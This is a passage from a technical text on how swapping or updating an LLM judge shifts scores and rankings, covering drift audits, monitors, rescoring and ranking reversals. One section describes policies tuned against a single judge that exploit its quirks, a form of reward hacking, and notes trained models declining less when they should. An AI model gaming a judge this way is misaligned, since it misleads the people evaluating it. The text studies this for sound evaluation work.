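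Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", which he defined as the average score changing while weighted kappa stays within 0.02 of its old value. The audit describes this hypothesis as refuted because kappa changed along with the average score in four of the five replacements. Someone monitoring kappa could therefore have noticed the drift in those four cases.

"Refuted" is a strong word for two of the replacements. The Opus interval missed the equivalence limit by only 0.001. The Llama interval includes both zero and values beyond the limit, so kappa may or may not have changed.

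The result also depends on the measure. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average fell by 133 points while the correlation with human scores rose slightly, so a team that monitored only the correlation would have missed the drop.

Sunkavalli used all the judges through one hosting platform, so the differences may come from the software that served the models as well as from the models.

### Scoring the same responses with both versions

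When a policy's average drops, the judge may have changed, or the policy may have become worse. Scoring stored responses again separates the two. Let $V_{\text{old}}(\text{then})$ be the average that the old judge gave to earlier responses, and $V_{\text{new}}(\text{now})$ the average that the new judge gives to current ones. Then

$$V_{\text{new}}(\text{now})-V_{\text{old}}(\text{then})=\big[V_{\text{new}}(\text{now})-V_{\text{new}}(\text{then})\big]+\big[V_{\text{new}}(\text{then})-V_{\text{old}}(\text{then})\big]$$

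The first bracket compares the responses while keeping the judge constant. The second compares the judges while keeping the responses constant.

Suppose A's average was 0.58 last spring and is 0.50 now. The shop has the new judge score the spring replies, and their average is 0.52. The change of judge therefore accounts for 0.06 of the drop, and the remaining 0.02 comes from the policy or from customers asking harder questions.

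If the old judge still works, the shop can also have it score the current replies. This gives a second estimate of the policy's change, which will differ from the first if the replacement affects the old and new replies differently. The last chance to do this is between the deprecation notice and the shutdown date. The shop also needs to check that its software calls the judge instead of returning stored scores.

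Regular checks need only a few fixed probe items. Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at three points during the study, and this revealed the loss of Sonnet 4, which refused all 12 requests. Detecting a small change in scores takes more items. The evaluator subtracts each item's old score from its new one and tests whether the average difference differs from zero. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, their average has a standard error of 11 points with 20 essays and 5 points with 100. With 20 essays, a shift of 133 points would be obvious, but a shift of 19 points could easily be missed.

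Sunkavalli's simulations are consistent with this. With 20 essays, the test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86 percent of the time and gave false alarms in 4 to 6 percent of cases. Detecting the 19-point shift for Opus required about 100 essays. The probe items don't need human labels to detect a change, but they do need them to show which version is closer to human judgement.

### The anchor audit

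Zhang and Yang propose running a check of about 200 judge calls before a new judge version scores anything important. The old and new versions both score a set of probe items that includes known good and known flawed examples. The evaluator then asks three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half of its scores have the same value, or good and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
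| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Score old responses again, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10 percent of items move across the pass mark | Recalibrate |

Answering the first question requires both warning signs. When Zhang and Yang resampled their probe items, the difference in scores between good and flawed items exposed the faulty Mistral judge only 51 percent of the time. The share of identical scores was a much clearer signal.

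They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and 12.5 percent of the probe items crossed the pass mark, so the audit recommended recalibration. It made the same recommendation for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash. Each test used 288 calls, because both versions scored all 48 items three times.

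However, these trials applied only the thresholds for lost resolution and for the pass mark. The ranking test would have changed the advice for the GPT pair to rescoring, because the rank correlation between the two versions (0.85) was lower than the correlations between repeated runs of each version (0.89 and 0.92). The ranking test also flags the replacement of Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, although Zhang and Yang describe that change as mainly a moved origin. In its current form, the test may detect small changes in order that matter little for a policy's average.

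The audit also does not reliably measure the size of a shift. For the GPT pair, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations on the pool, compared with 0.45 on the probe items, and 33 percent of proposals crossed the pass mark. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the probe items than on the pool. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger check on ordinary items when a result is close to a threshold.

### Monitoring a live system

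A team may not know whether or when its judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method for systems in which both the policy and the judge can change at any time. One monitor checks for a fall in the judge's scores on new responses, and a second checks for changes in the judge itself.

1. Before monitoring starts, collect 200 responses with human scores. Have the judge score them, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
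2. After every five new responses, have the current judge score one of the 200 again, chosen at random.
3. Compare the new gap with the recorded average and update a running total, which grows when the gap keeps differing in the same direction.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches a set limit.
5. Blame the judge if this alarm comes before the policy alarm or within a set number of responses after it. Otherwise blame the policy.

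The waiting period in the last step is the guard window. The running total works like a gambler's money. For a judge score $J_i$ and a human score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1, the gap and the total are

$$g_i=\frac{J_i-h_i+1}{2},\qquad M_i=M_{i-1}\big[1+\lambda_i\,(g_0-g_i)\big],\qquad M_0=1$$

Here $g_0$ is the average gap at the start, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. This version is a bet that the judge has become stricter, and a second version with the sign reversed is a bet that it has become more lenient.

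If the judge hasn't changed, $g_i$ equals $g_0$ on average and the bets bring no expected profit. By Ville's inequality, a total that starts at 1, never goes below zero and isn't expected to grow has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Five rubric criteria and two directions give ten totals. Li raises an alarm when any total reaches 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent.

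If a new version lowers every score by 0.15, then $g_0-g_i$ is 0.075, and a constant bet of 1 multiplies the total by 1.075 at each check. The total passes 100 after 64 checks, or 320 new responses. Real gaps vary from item to item, so the number of checks needed varies too.

The method limits some errors but not others.

| What has changed | Possible wrong verdict | Limit on its probability in Li's experiments |
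|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either the policy or the judge has changed | 20% |
| Only the policy | The judge has changed | 10% |
| The judge | The policy has changed | No fixed limit |

The last error occurs when the policy monitor raises its alarm first and the guard window ends before the judge monitor raises its own. The probability of this error is $P(T_{\text{policy}}+G<T_{\text{judge}})$, where $T_{\text{policy}}$ and $T_{\text{judge}}$ are the times of the two alarms and $G$ is the length of the window. A longer window or more frequent checks reduce this probability. In the conclusion, Li describes this error as limited in the same way as the others, but the proofs do not establish such a limit.

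The false-alarm limit also holds only if the starting gap is exact, and Li treats the judge's stored first scores as exact. If a judge's scores vary between calls, a single set of scores only estimates its average gap, and over a very long period even a small error in that estimate could trigger a false alarm.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 responses from two datasets, one of rated assistant replies and one of summaries. The change came after response 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The main results below use a guard window of 300 for the stricter prompt.

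| Change in the judge | Assistant replies: judge correctly blamed | Summaries: judge correctly blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Same model with a stricter prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The new Gemini version raised average scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. The method typically detected the change after about 500 responses for the assistant replies and 555 for the summaries. It never attributed the change to the policy, but that error was very unlikely because the policy monitor responds only to falling scores.

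The stricter prompt is the harder test because it lowered most scores and so could trigger both monitors. With a guard window of 50, the method attributed the drop to the policy in 29 of the 120 runs on assistant replies. A window of 300 reduced this to 10. In half of the runs, the policy had also become worse. The method attributes the drop only to the judge in such cases, so a real decline can remain hidden until the team has dealt with the judge.

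The method needs enough checks to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the policy. When Li used only 50 labelled responses and one check per 20 new ones, the method wrongly attributed the change to the policy in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, because the policy monitor reacted to the faulty scores long before the judge monitor could. Frequent checks raise the cost, but the recommended setup still cost about 64 percent as much as having the main judge score every response, partly because a cheaper model scores most of them.

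Li also tested a simpler approach that repeats an ordinary significance test after each check. It raised false alarms in 75 percent of the streams of assistant replies where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to find a difference by luck.

All of this depends on the human scores remaining valid. If the shop changes its returns policy, a reply that staff once marked as correct may now be wrong, and the gap will grow even though the judge hasn't become worse. The 200 responses then need new labels. The monitor also combines all topics, so it may not detect a change in the judge that affects only one.

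### When to recalibrate and when to rescore

Recalibration converts one judge version's scores to the other's scale, using a rule estimated from a set of test items. It can be enough if the goal is only to estimate a policy's average score and the test items resemble that policy's responses.

Sunkavalli simulated replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which would have made a group of students appear 133 points worse. Adjusting each version's scores to match human scores on 100 essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. A single adjustment had a standard error of 6.6 points, which a confidence interval should account for.

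Fitting a score conversion to unusual test items can increase the difference between the old and new judges' scores. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion to 24 of their probe items and applied it to other proposals. For Gemma, this increased the difference from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The old judge had given the probe items only scores from 6 to 8, too narrow a range to estimate the slope. When fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals instead, the conversion typically removed about three quarters of Qwen's average shift. For Gemma, it removed only about a quarter, even with 80 proposals.

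Comparing policies is harder because a new judge can shift their scores by different amounts. Suppose it lowers policy A's average by 0.02 and policy B's by 0.10. If the shop estimates the correction from A's responses and adds 0.02 to both averages, B's value is still 0.08 too low. The safe solution is to have the new judge score both policies' stored responses. The shop doesn't need the old judge or another run of the policies for this, but it does need to have kept the responses and not just their scores.

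Rescoring is also necessary when the ranking of individual responses matters. An increasing conversion keeps responses in the same order, so it can't reproduce changes in their ranking. After a straight-line conversion, the differences between old and new scores on individual proposals still had more than 92 percent of their original spread for both Qwen and Gemma. Much of that spread was chance for Qwen, because the differences were only weakly reproducible when the judges scored the proposals again. The differences for Gemma were highly reproducible, so the order had really changed.

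Recalibration reduces pass-mark errors but leaves many of them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put a proposal on opposite sides of the mark in 33 percent of cases before recalibration and 19 percent after it. In Sunkavalli's audit, which used human scores as the reference, Nova Lite put 57 percent of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point mark before adjustment and 26 percent after it.

If the new judge gives identical scores to responses that the old judge distinguished, converting those scores or repeating the scoring won't reveal which responses are better. The team can keep the old judge while it remains available, choose another model, or try a different prompt and repeat the audit.

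## When does a different judge change which policy wins?

A different judge changes which of two policies wins if it raises the losing policy's value relative to the winner's by more than the original gap. In the studies below, changing the judge often changed the winner when the gap was narrow, but usually not when it was wide. However, one judge also reversed several comparisons in which human voters had clearly preferred one policy.

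### The condition for a reversal

Let $D_s=V_s(B)-V_s(A)$ be B's lead under specification $s$. If the evaluator replaces $s$ with $t$, the lead becomes

$$D_t=D_s+\Big(\big[V_t(B)-V_s(B)\big]-\big[V_t(A)-V_s(A)\big]\Big)$$

The large bracket is B's shift minus A's shift, so any shift common to both policies cancels. If B leads under $s$, A wins under $t$ only when this bracket is negative and larger in absolute value than $D_s$.

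In the shop, the reworded instruction cut B's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, but B stayed ahead because long replies still scored higher than short ones. A judge that gave long replies 0.4 and short ones 0.5 would put A ahead by 0.06.

The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. The original judge estimates B's lead at 0.24 when the true lead is 0.12, which is a serious error, but it still correctly ranks B first.

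We can also calculate how often a reversal should happen. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the policies' mean values over all accepted judges, and suppose the interaction is normal with standard deviation $\tau_D$. A randomly chosen judge then scores the worse policy higher with probability $p=\Phi(-|\Delta|/\tau_D)$, and two randomly chosen judges rank the policies differently with probability $2p(1-p)$. The table uses the earlier value of 0.019 for $\tau_D$ and assumes enough items to make sampling error negligible.

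| Gap in mean value | One judge prefers the worse policy | Two judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 25% |
| 0.04 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.12 | almost never | almost never |

### One pair that reverses and one that does not

*Pinned and Still Unstable* gives an example of each. Four judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline on Arena-Hard, and each judge did this ten times. The table shows how many times out of ten Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above another model.

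| Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat a much smaller Gemini model under every judge, but it beat Qwen3-235B only when it was also the judge. Each judge picked the same winner in all ten runs, so chance variation between runs can't explain this reversal.

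The pattern fits self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, but truncation could also explain it. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens, and this limit cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, about 13 percent by a conservative count. If one judge penalises unfinished answers more than another does, policies that write long answers lose more under that judge. The paper does not separate the two explanations.

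The study tested 15 such orderings, which its author expected based on model size, generation or public rankings. With Gemini as the judge, 12 held in all ten runs. Only 8 held in every run with every judge that scored them, so the paper concludes that adding a second judge overturns a third of the orderings that one judge reproduces.

That conclusion depends on a strict rule that counts one deviating run as a failure. Of the four orderings that the other judges overturned, one failed because Sonnet 4.5 reversed it in a single run. Another looks more like a tie than a disagreement, because the two Sonnet judges reversed it in six runs out of ten and Haiku split evenly. A judge consistently reversed the ordering in only two cases. One is the Qwen comparison above. In the other, Haiku ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above Gemini 2.5 Flash on AlpacaEval 2, but this preference disappeared under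 one of two adjustments for answer length.

Two of the 15 orderings failed under every judge, so the expectation itself may have been wrong.

### Running a judge again and replacing it

The winner can change even when the judge stays the same. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick a win rate of 39.6 percent and Llama 3.3 70B a win rate of 39.3 percent. Llama 3.3 70B came out ahead in four of the ten runs, even though the inputs were identical and the temperature was 0.

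*Pinned and Still Unstable* measured how often two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts on the same item. On Arena-Hard, the rate was 4.9 percent for Gemini, 5.2 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 3.6 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 percent for Haiku. The true rates may be higher, because the platform may sometimes have returned stored replies. The study accessed its judges through aliases rather than dated snapshots, although the platform reported a constant version for each.

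Most of these changes averaged out. No model beat the baseline in one run and lost to it in another, and each judge ranked the same model first in all its runs. The middle of the ranking was less stable. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the set of top three models differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Switching to a different judge changed the ranking of models more than rerunning the same judge did. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.90 to 0.98 between two runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard, but was often much lower between different judges.

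| Judges compared | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | not available |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | not available |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | not available |

Ten models form 45 pairs. A correlation of 0.42 means that the judges rank about 13 of those pairs in opposite orders, and a correlation of 0.96 means that they do so for about one.

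The ranges overstate the difference between the two benchmarks because Sonnet 4.6, which accounts for the two lowest correlations on Arena-Hard, never finished AlpacaEval. Among the judges that completed both, the correlations are 0.64 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard and 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval.

The truncated answers may explain part of the remaining difference, because the token limit barely affected AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were also too close to order reliably from the 500 prompts when Gemini was the judge. Two judges may order such a pair differently on these prompts but agree on a larger set, so some of the reversals probably come from the limited sample.

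### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Comparing judges only with each other doesn't show which of them agree with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges from three providers compare pairs of responses that people had already voted on. The responses came from Chatbot Arena, where a user sees answers from two unnamed systems and picks one. Han and Kim used 4,000 of these comparisons, called battles, between nine systems. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the judges' verdicts.

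Each judge saw every battle in both orders. A system won if the judge picked it both times; otherwise the battle counted as a tie. Han and Kim then ranked the systems with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses.

On individual battles, the judges agreed only weakly with the voters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 with a median of 0.22. Ties contribute to these low values because Han and Kim removed tied votes, so a judge's tie could never match the voter's choice.

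Such disagreements do not always average out and leave the ranking intact. Han and Kim had predicted a median rank correlation above 0.8 with the voters' ranking, but found a median of 0.67, with correlations ranging from 0.17 to 0.89.

| Judge | Rank correlation with voters | System pairs in the opposite order (of 36) | Significant winners found (of 23) | Winners that match the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
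| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 14 | 7 |

The last two columns cover the 23 pairs of systems where the votes showed a significant winner. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 of them and was right on seven of those, no better than chance. The 23 pairs were not near ties, since with roughly 120 votes per pair, a significant winner needs at least about 58 percent of the votes.

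More verdicts from the same judge would not have helped much. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles and checked how many battles a judge needed to pick the voters' winner in at least 95 percent of the samples. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 battles for 22 of the 23 pairs tested. Luna fell short on 16 pairs at every sample size, Opus on 8 and Sonnet on 6.

The judges' preferences for particular providers help explain these results. The next table shows how much higher or lower each judge scored a provider's systems than the voters did, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

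| | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems | Anthropic's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the voters' ranking | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 7, 8 and 9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.25 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite differed from the voters by about 10 to 16 points, but mostly by scoring the voters' highest-ranked systems higher and the lowest-ranked lower. This widened the existing gaps, so the winners stayed the same. Luna shifted scores in the opposite direction. A shift of 25 points would raise a system's win rate from 30 percent to 55 percent.

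Judges' bias towards their own providers' systems explains only part of this. Flash-Lite, Opus and Sonnet favoured their own providers' systems, but Haiku scored Anthropic's systems lower than the voters did, and Luna favoured Anthropic's systems over OpenAI's.

Han and Kim can't say why Luna did so badly. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering. This may have hurt Luna, but it doesn't make every judge do badly, since Haiku also ran without reasoning and was one of the two best judges.

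### Why agreement between two judges settled little

A developer without human labels might check a conclusion with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this approach on the same 23 pairs, using the three low-cost judges.

| Judges | Pairs with the same significant winner | Winners that match the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

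On average, 80 percent of a single judge's conclusions matched the votes, compared with 90 percent of the conclusions that two judges shared. The improvement supported Han and Kim's prediction, but all of it came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on the same 22 of 23 pairs, so checking one against the other did not improve accuracy. Checking either against Luna left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion.

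When two judges both prefer system X to system Y, the developer can't tell from their verdicts alone why they agree. Both may share the voters' preferences, in which case the second judge added no information. One may be unreliable and have agreed on this pair anyway. Or both may share a preference that the voters don't have, in which case the agreed winner is wrong.

The counts include an error shared by judges from three different providers. Haiku's result differed from the votes on only one pair, and Flash-Lite and Luna both gave the same result as Haiku there.

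Disagreement is more informative, but it doesn't identify the faulty judge. Haiku and Luna named opposite winners on six pairs, so one of them had to differ from the voters on each pair. It was Luna every time, but a developer would need the votes to learn that.

The similar preferences of Haiku and Flash-Lite also show that using judges from different providers doesn't guarantee independent judgments. In battles where none of the three low-cost judges declared a tie, all three disagreed with the voter at once 15.8 percent of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 percent.

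Some of these shared disagreements may come from the voter rather than the judges. Each battle has only one user's vote, and when that user picks the answer most people would reject, every good judge disagrees with the vote. Han and Kim cite a similar result from the Arena team, who found that when twelve judges all chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. Averaging many votes reduces this noise, so conclusions about pairs of systems are more reliable than those about single battles.

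The study also compares only nine systems, so a single pair in the wrong order changes the rank correlation by about 0.06. For every judge, random disagreements at the observed rate could have produced the observed rank correlation, so the correlation alone is not evidence of a systematic preference. The table of provider preferences is stronger evidence because each figure in it draws on 870 to 2,163 battles.

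Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges, citing practical reasons. The votes record what users liked in 2025, not which answer was correct. Opus and Sonnet may have matched the votes less well than the smaller Haiku because they give more weight to correctness than to presentation, but the study did not test this.

### Cases in which the ranking largely held

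Other work has found that system rankings are more stable than individual verdicts. Han and Kim describe a study by Gera and colleagues that compared 48 judge configurations and found that a judge's accuracy on individual responses can differ from its ability to rank systems. They also cite Brocai and Becker, who found that disagreements are concentrated in pairs of similar quality, where reversing a verdict changes the ranking least.

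Two recent benchmark papers checked their rankings with other judges. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that process text, images and audio can identify the right person in a set of profiles and answer questions about that person. For about half of the 750 questions, the right person was missing from the profiles, so the model should have declined to answer. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers to the other questions.

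When Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the judge, the new ranking of 11 models had a correlation of 0.89 or 0.91 with the original one, and the top model stayed the same. However, a keyword search, not the judge, scored the 359 questions that a model should have declined. Oh and colleagues' main measure is

$$\text{calibrated accuracy}=\frac{391\times\text{judged accuracy}+359\times\text{keyword accuracy}}{750}$$

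so nearly half of it cannot change with the judge. On the judged questions alone, the correlations were only 0.63 and 0.66. Most of the apparent stability therefore came from the part of the score that needs no judge. The check also used an earlier group of models than the benchmark's final results.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice needs that a user implies but does not state. GPT-5.4 judged the responses, then Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 rejudged a sample of 50 dialogues involving seven models.

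The Recovery part of the benchmark tests whether a model offers something useful after the user says the task is finished. GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges, but its lead over whichever model came second was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. Switching from GPT-5.4 to either of the other judges cut the lead by more than 17 points, so a model that had led by only 10 points could easily have lost first place.

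The overall winner changed with the judge. GPT-5.5 led when GPT-5.4 was the judge, and Qwen3.5-397B led with each of the other two. The paper's summary says that judge swaps preserve the rankings, which is too strong given this result. All three judges also used rubrics written by GPT-5.4, so swapping judges would not have revealed any advantage those rubrics gave to OpenAI's models.

Both benchmarks report Spearman's rank correlation, which usually gives higher values than Kendall's for the same rankings. In Han and Kim's data, a Kendall correlation of 0.67 corresponded to a Spearman correlation of 0.78. ProactBench's overall Spearman correlations of 0.64 to 0.89 are therefore not clearly better than Han and Kim's results, even though only one of the two papers describes its rankings as preserved.

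### Gap size, number of systems and task

Equally sensitive judges can produce very different rank correlations, depending on the size of the gaps between the policies' mean values. Suppose ten policies have evenly spaced mean values, $\tau_D$ is 0.019 for every pair, and two judges drawn at random rank them. Summing the chance of disagreement over all 45 pairs gives these results.

| Distance between neighbours | Expected pairs in opposite orders | Expected Kendall correlation |
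|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.99 |

Including a few very weak models in a benchmark will therefore make its ranking look more stable, even if the judges disagree just as much about the leading models. The correlation of the whole ranking is little help in choosing between the top two.

But the gap has to be compared with the interaction, which can also be large. Luna reversed pairs that had a clear winner in the votes, because it favored one provider by more than the winner's margin.

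Kendall's correlation is a coarse measure when there are few systems. One reversed pair changes it by 0.10 among seven systems and by 0.04 among ten. If more systems fill the same range of quality, the gaps between them narrow and more pairs can reverse, although each reversal changes the correlation less.

Changing the judge should matter less on tasks that leave less room for preference. In Omni-Persona, the judge decides whether an answer is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol and the original judge agreed on 81 to 92 percent of answers, depending on the model, with a kappa of 0.61 to 0.81. In ProactBench, where judges decide whether a suggestion is useful enough, kappa between judges was only 0.35 to 0.46.

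But the Omni-Persona result also shows the limits of this explanation. Its judges agreed well on single answers, but their model rankings had a correlation of only about 0.65 on the judged questions. Disagreement on one answer in ten can reorder models whose accuracy differs by a few points if the new judge is stricter with some models than with others. None of these studies varied gap size, number of systems and task separately, so they can't show how much each contributes.

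### Policies trained against one judge

When a developer uses a judge's scores to train a policy or choose its prompt, the process favours whatever that judge rewards, including its errors. The same judge is therefore likely to score the policy higher, relative to its competitors, than another judge would.

Suppose the shop keeps adjusting B's prompt to raise its score with the original judge, until B writes only long replies. The table compares B's value before and after these changes under different ways of scoring.

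| Scores for short and long replies | B before | B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| Staff labels: 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.70 | +0.04 |
| Another judge: 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |

The improvement looks twice as large as it is when scored by the judge that guided the changes. A judge that penalizes long replies scores the old prompt higher than the new one.

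Selection alone has this effect, even without training. Suppose a developer tries many prompts whose mean values over all judges have a standard deviation of 0.02, while the judge-specific part of their scores has a standard deviation of 0.03. If both are normal and independent, a prompt that scores 0.05 above the average with one judge has an expected advantage over all judges of

$$0.05\times\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2+0.03^2}\approx 0.015$$

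The other 0.035 is specific to that judge and should disappear, on average, when an unrelated judge scores the same responses. Adding more items cannot remove it, because the judge really does score the chosen prompt higher. For the same reason, it would be wrong to treat the training judge's effect on the trained policy as a random draw with an average of zero.

This is a prediction rather than a measured result, but Oh and colleagues ran related training experiments. They trained four models with rewards for identifying the right person and answering correctly, and for declining when the person was missing. Accuracy on the judged questions rose by 1.8 to 9.2 percentage points, but the models declined less often when they should have, and calibrated accuracy fell by 0.8 to 4.0 points. Oh and colleagues tested the fall in calibrated accuracy for two of the models, and it was not statistically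 significant for either.

The trained models therefore win if only the judged questions count, but the untrained models score slightly higher overall. This comparison changes which questions count rather than which judge scores them. A more direct test would have several judges, including the one that supplied the training reward, score the same responses from a policy before and after training.

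A judge from another provider can still mislead in such a test if it shares the training judge's preferences, as Haiku and Flash-Lite shared theirs. It may reward the same habits the policy learned in training, and so score the policy as improved when people would see no improvement.

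## Is judge sensitivity variance, bias or a change of target?

Judge sensitivity can be variance, bias or a change of target, depending on what changed in the judge's specification and what the evaluator wants to estimate. A paraphrase is best treated as variance, because the evaluator would have accepted either wording. A stricter rubric usually changes the target. A new model version usually has a different bias. But if the judge's score is itself the outcome, the version is part of the target.

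### One shift, three readings

Suppose an edit to the judge specification lowers B's value from 0.82 to 0.77. The size of the drop doesn't reveal what kind of change it is. The variance and bias readings split B's value under specification $s$ in different ways:

$$V_s(B)=\bar V(B)+\delta_s\quad\text{(variance)},\qquad V_s(B)=V_H(B)+b_s\quad\text{(bias)}$$

If judge sensitivity is variance, $\delta_s$ is a random draw that averages zero over the accepted specifications. If it is bias, $b_s$ is the fixed amount by which the estimate under specification $s$ differs from the single true value, here the mean human label. If the edit changed the target, 0.82 and 0.77 are correct values of different quantities, so there is no error to split into variance and bias.

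Variance and bias can both be present. Over a list of $K$ specifications,

$$\frac1K\sum_{s}\big(V_s-V_H\big)^2=\big(\bar V-V_H\big)^2+\tau^2$$

The shop's three wordings give estimates of 0.82, 0.58 and 0.70. The staff labels give 0.66, so the errors are 0.16, −0.08 and 0.04. Their mean square is 0.0112, of which 0.0096 is specification variance and 0.0016 is the square of the shared error (their mean, 0.04). Averaging the three wordings removes the specification variance but leaves the estimate 0.04 too high.

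We can decide which interpretation fits an edit by asking whether a judge that followed every instruction without error would change its scores.

| Edit | Would a perfect judge's scores change? | Best reading | When another reading fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No | Variance | Bias, for the error that all the wordings share |
| Stricter rubric | Yes | Change of target | Bias, if staff still mark only whether a reply solved the problem |
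| New model version | No | Bias | Change of target, if the judge's score is the outcome |

For the paraphrase, the shop has no reason to trust one wording more than the other, so it loses little by treating them as draws from the same collection.

In the earlier example, the stricter rubric reserved the top score for flawless replies and lowered B's value by 0.10. If the shop now wants flawless replies, the drop is correct, and the old rubric and old staff labels are both out of date. If the shop still only wants problems solved, the new rubric predicts the staff label less well than the old one did. Either way, the drop is not a chance fluctuation that averaging over more rubrics would remove.

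When two model versions disagree on the same task, at least one must be wrong about the human label. But versions are hard to treat as random draws, because providers release them one after another and a team often can't choose which one it gets. With human labels, a team can measure each version's error directly instead of guessing at a distribution of errors.

Many real edits change both the wording and the criteria. Yagubyan's second prompt, for example, used new wording and also dropped the list of criteria, so a perfect judge might have changed some verdicts but not others.

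### Fixed and random factors

In generalizability theory, the evaluator must state which conditions could have been different. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) gave the theory its standard form. The theory replaces the single true score with a universe score, the average a person would get over all the conditions the evaluator wants to generalize to.

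*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the theory with an invented essay test in which students write on several topics and several raters score each essay. Topics and raters are facets, or factors, meaning sets of similar conditions under which someone could have taken the measurement. Topics are a random factor if a new version of the test would use different ones, and a fixed factor if it would use the same ones.

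Whether topics are treated as random or fixed changes what counts as error. In Brennan's example, the variance between students is 0.25. Students also differ in which topics they do better on, and with three topics this interaction adds 0.05 to the variance of the average scores. The 0.05 is error if the topics are random, because other topics would have favoured other students, but it is part of what is being measured if they are fixed. The table applies both choices to the same data, with three topics and two raters.

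| | Topics random | Topics fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of universe scores | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Error variance when comparing students | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Universe-score share of the total | 0.74 | 0.88 |

For judges, policies replace students and specifications replace topics. The student-by-topic interaction then becomes the policy-by-specification interaction, which is error if the specification is random and a real difference between policies if it is fixed. We can't determine from the scores whether the specification is random or fixed.

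Most evaluations use one specification, which creates what *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) calls the "problem of one". For example, if students are tested on only one topic, nobody can separate their general ability from a talent for that topic. The analysis then treats the topic as fixed, even if the investigator didn't intend that.

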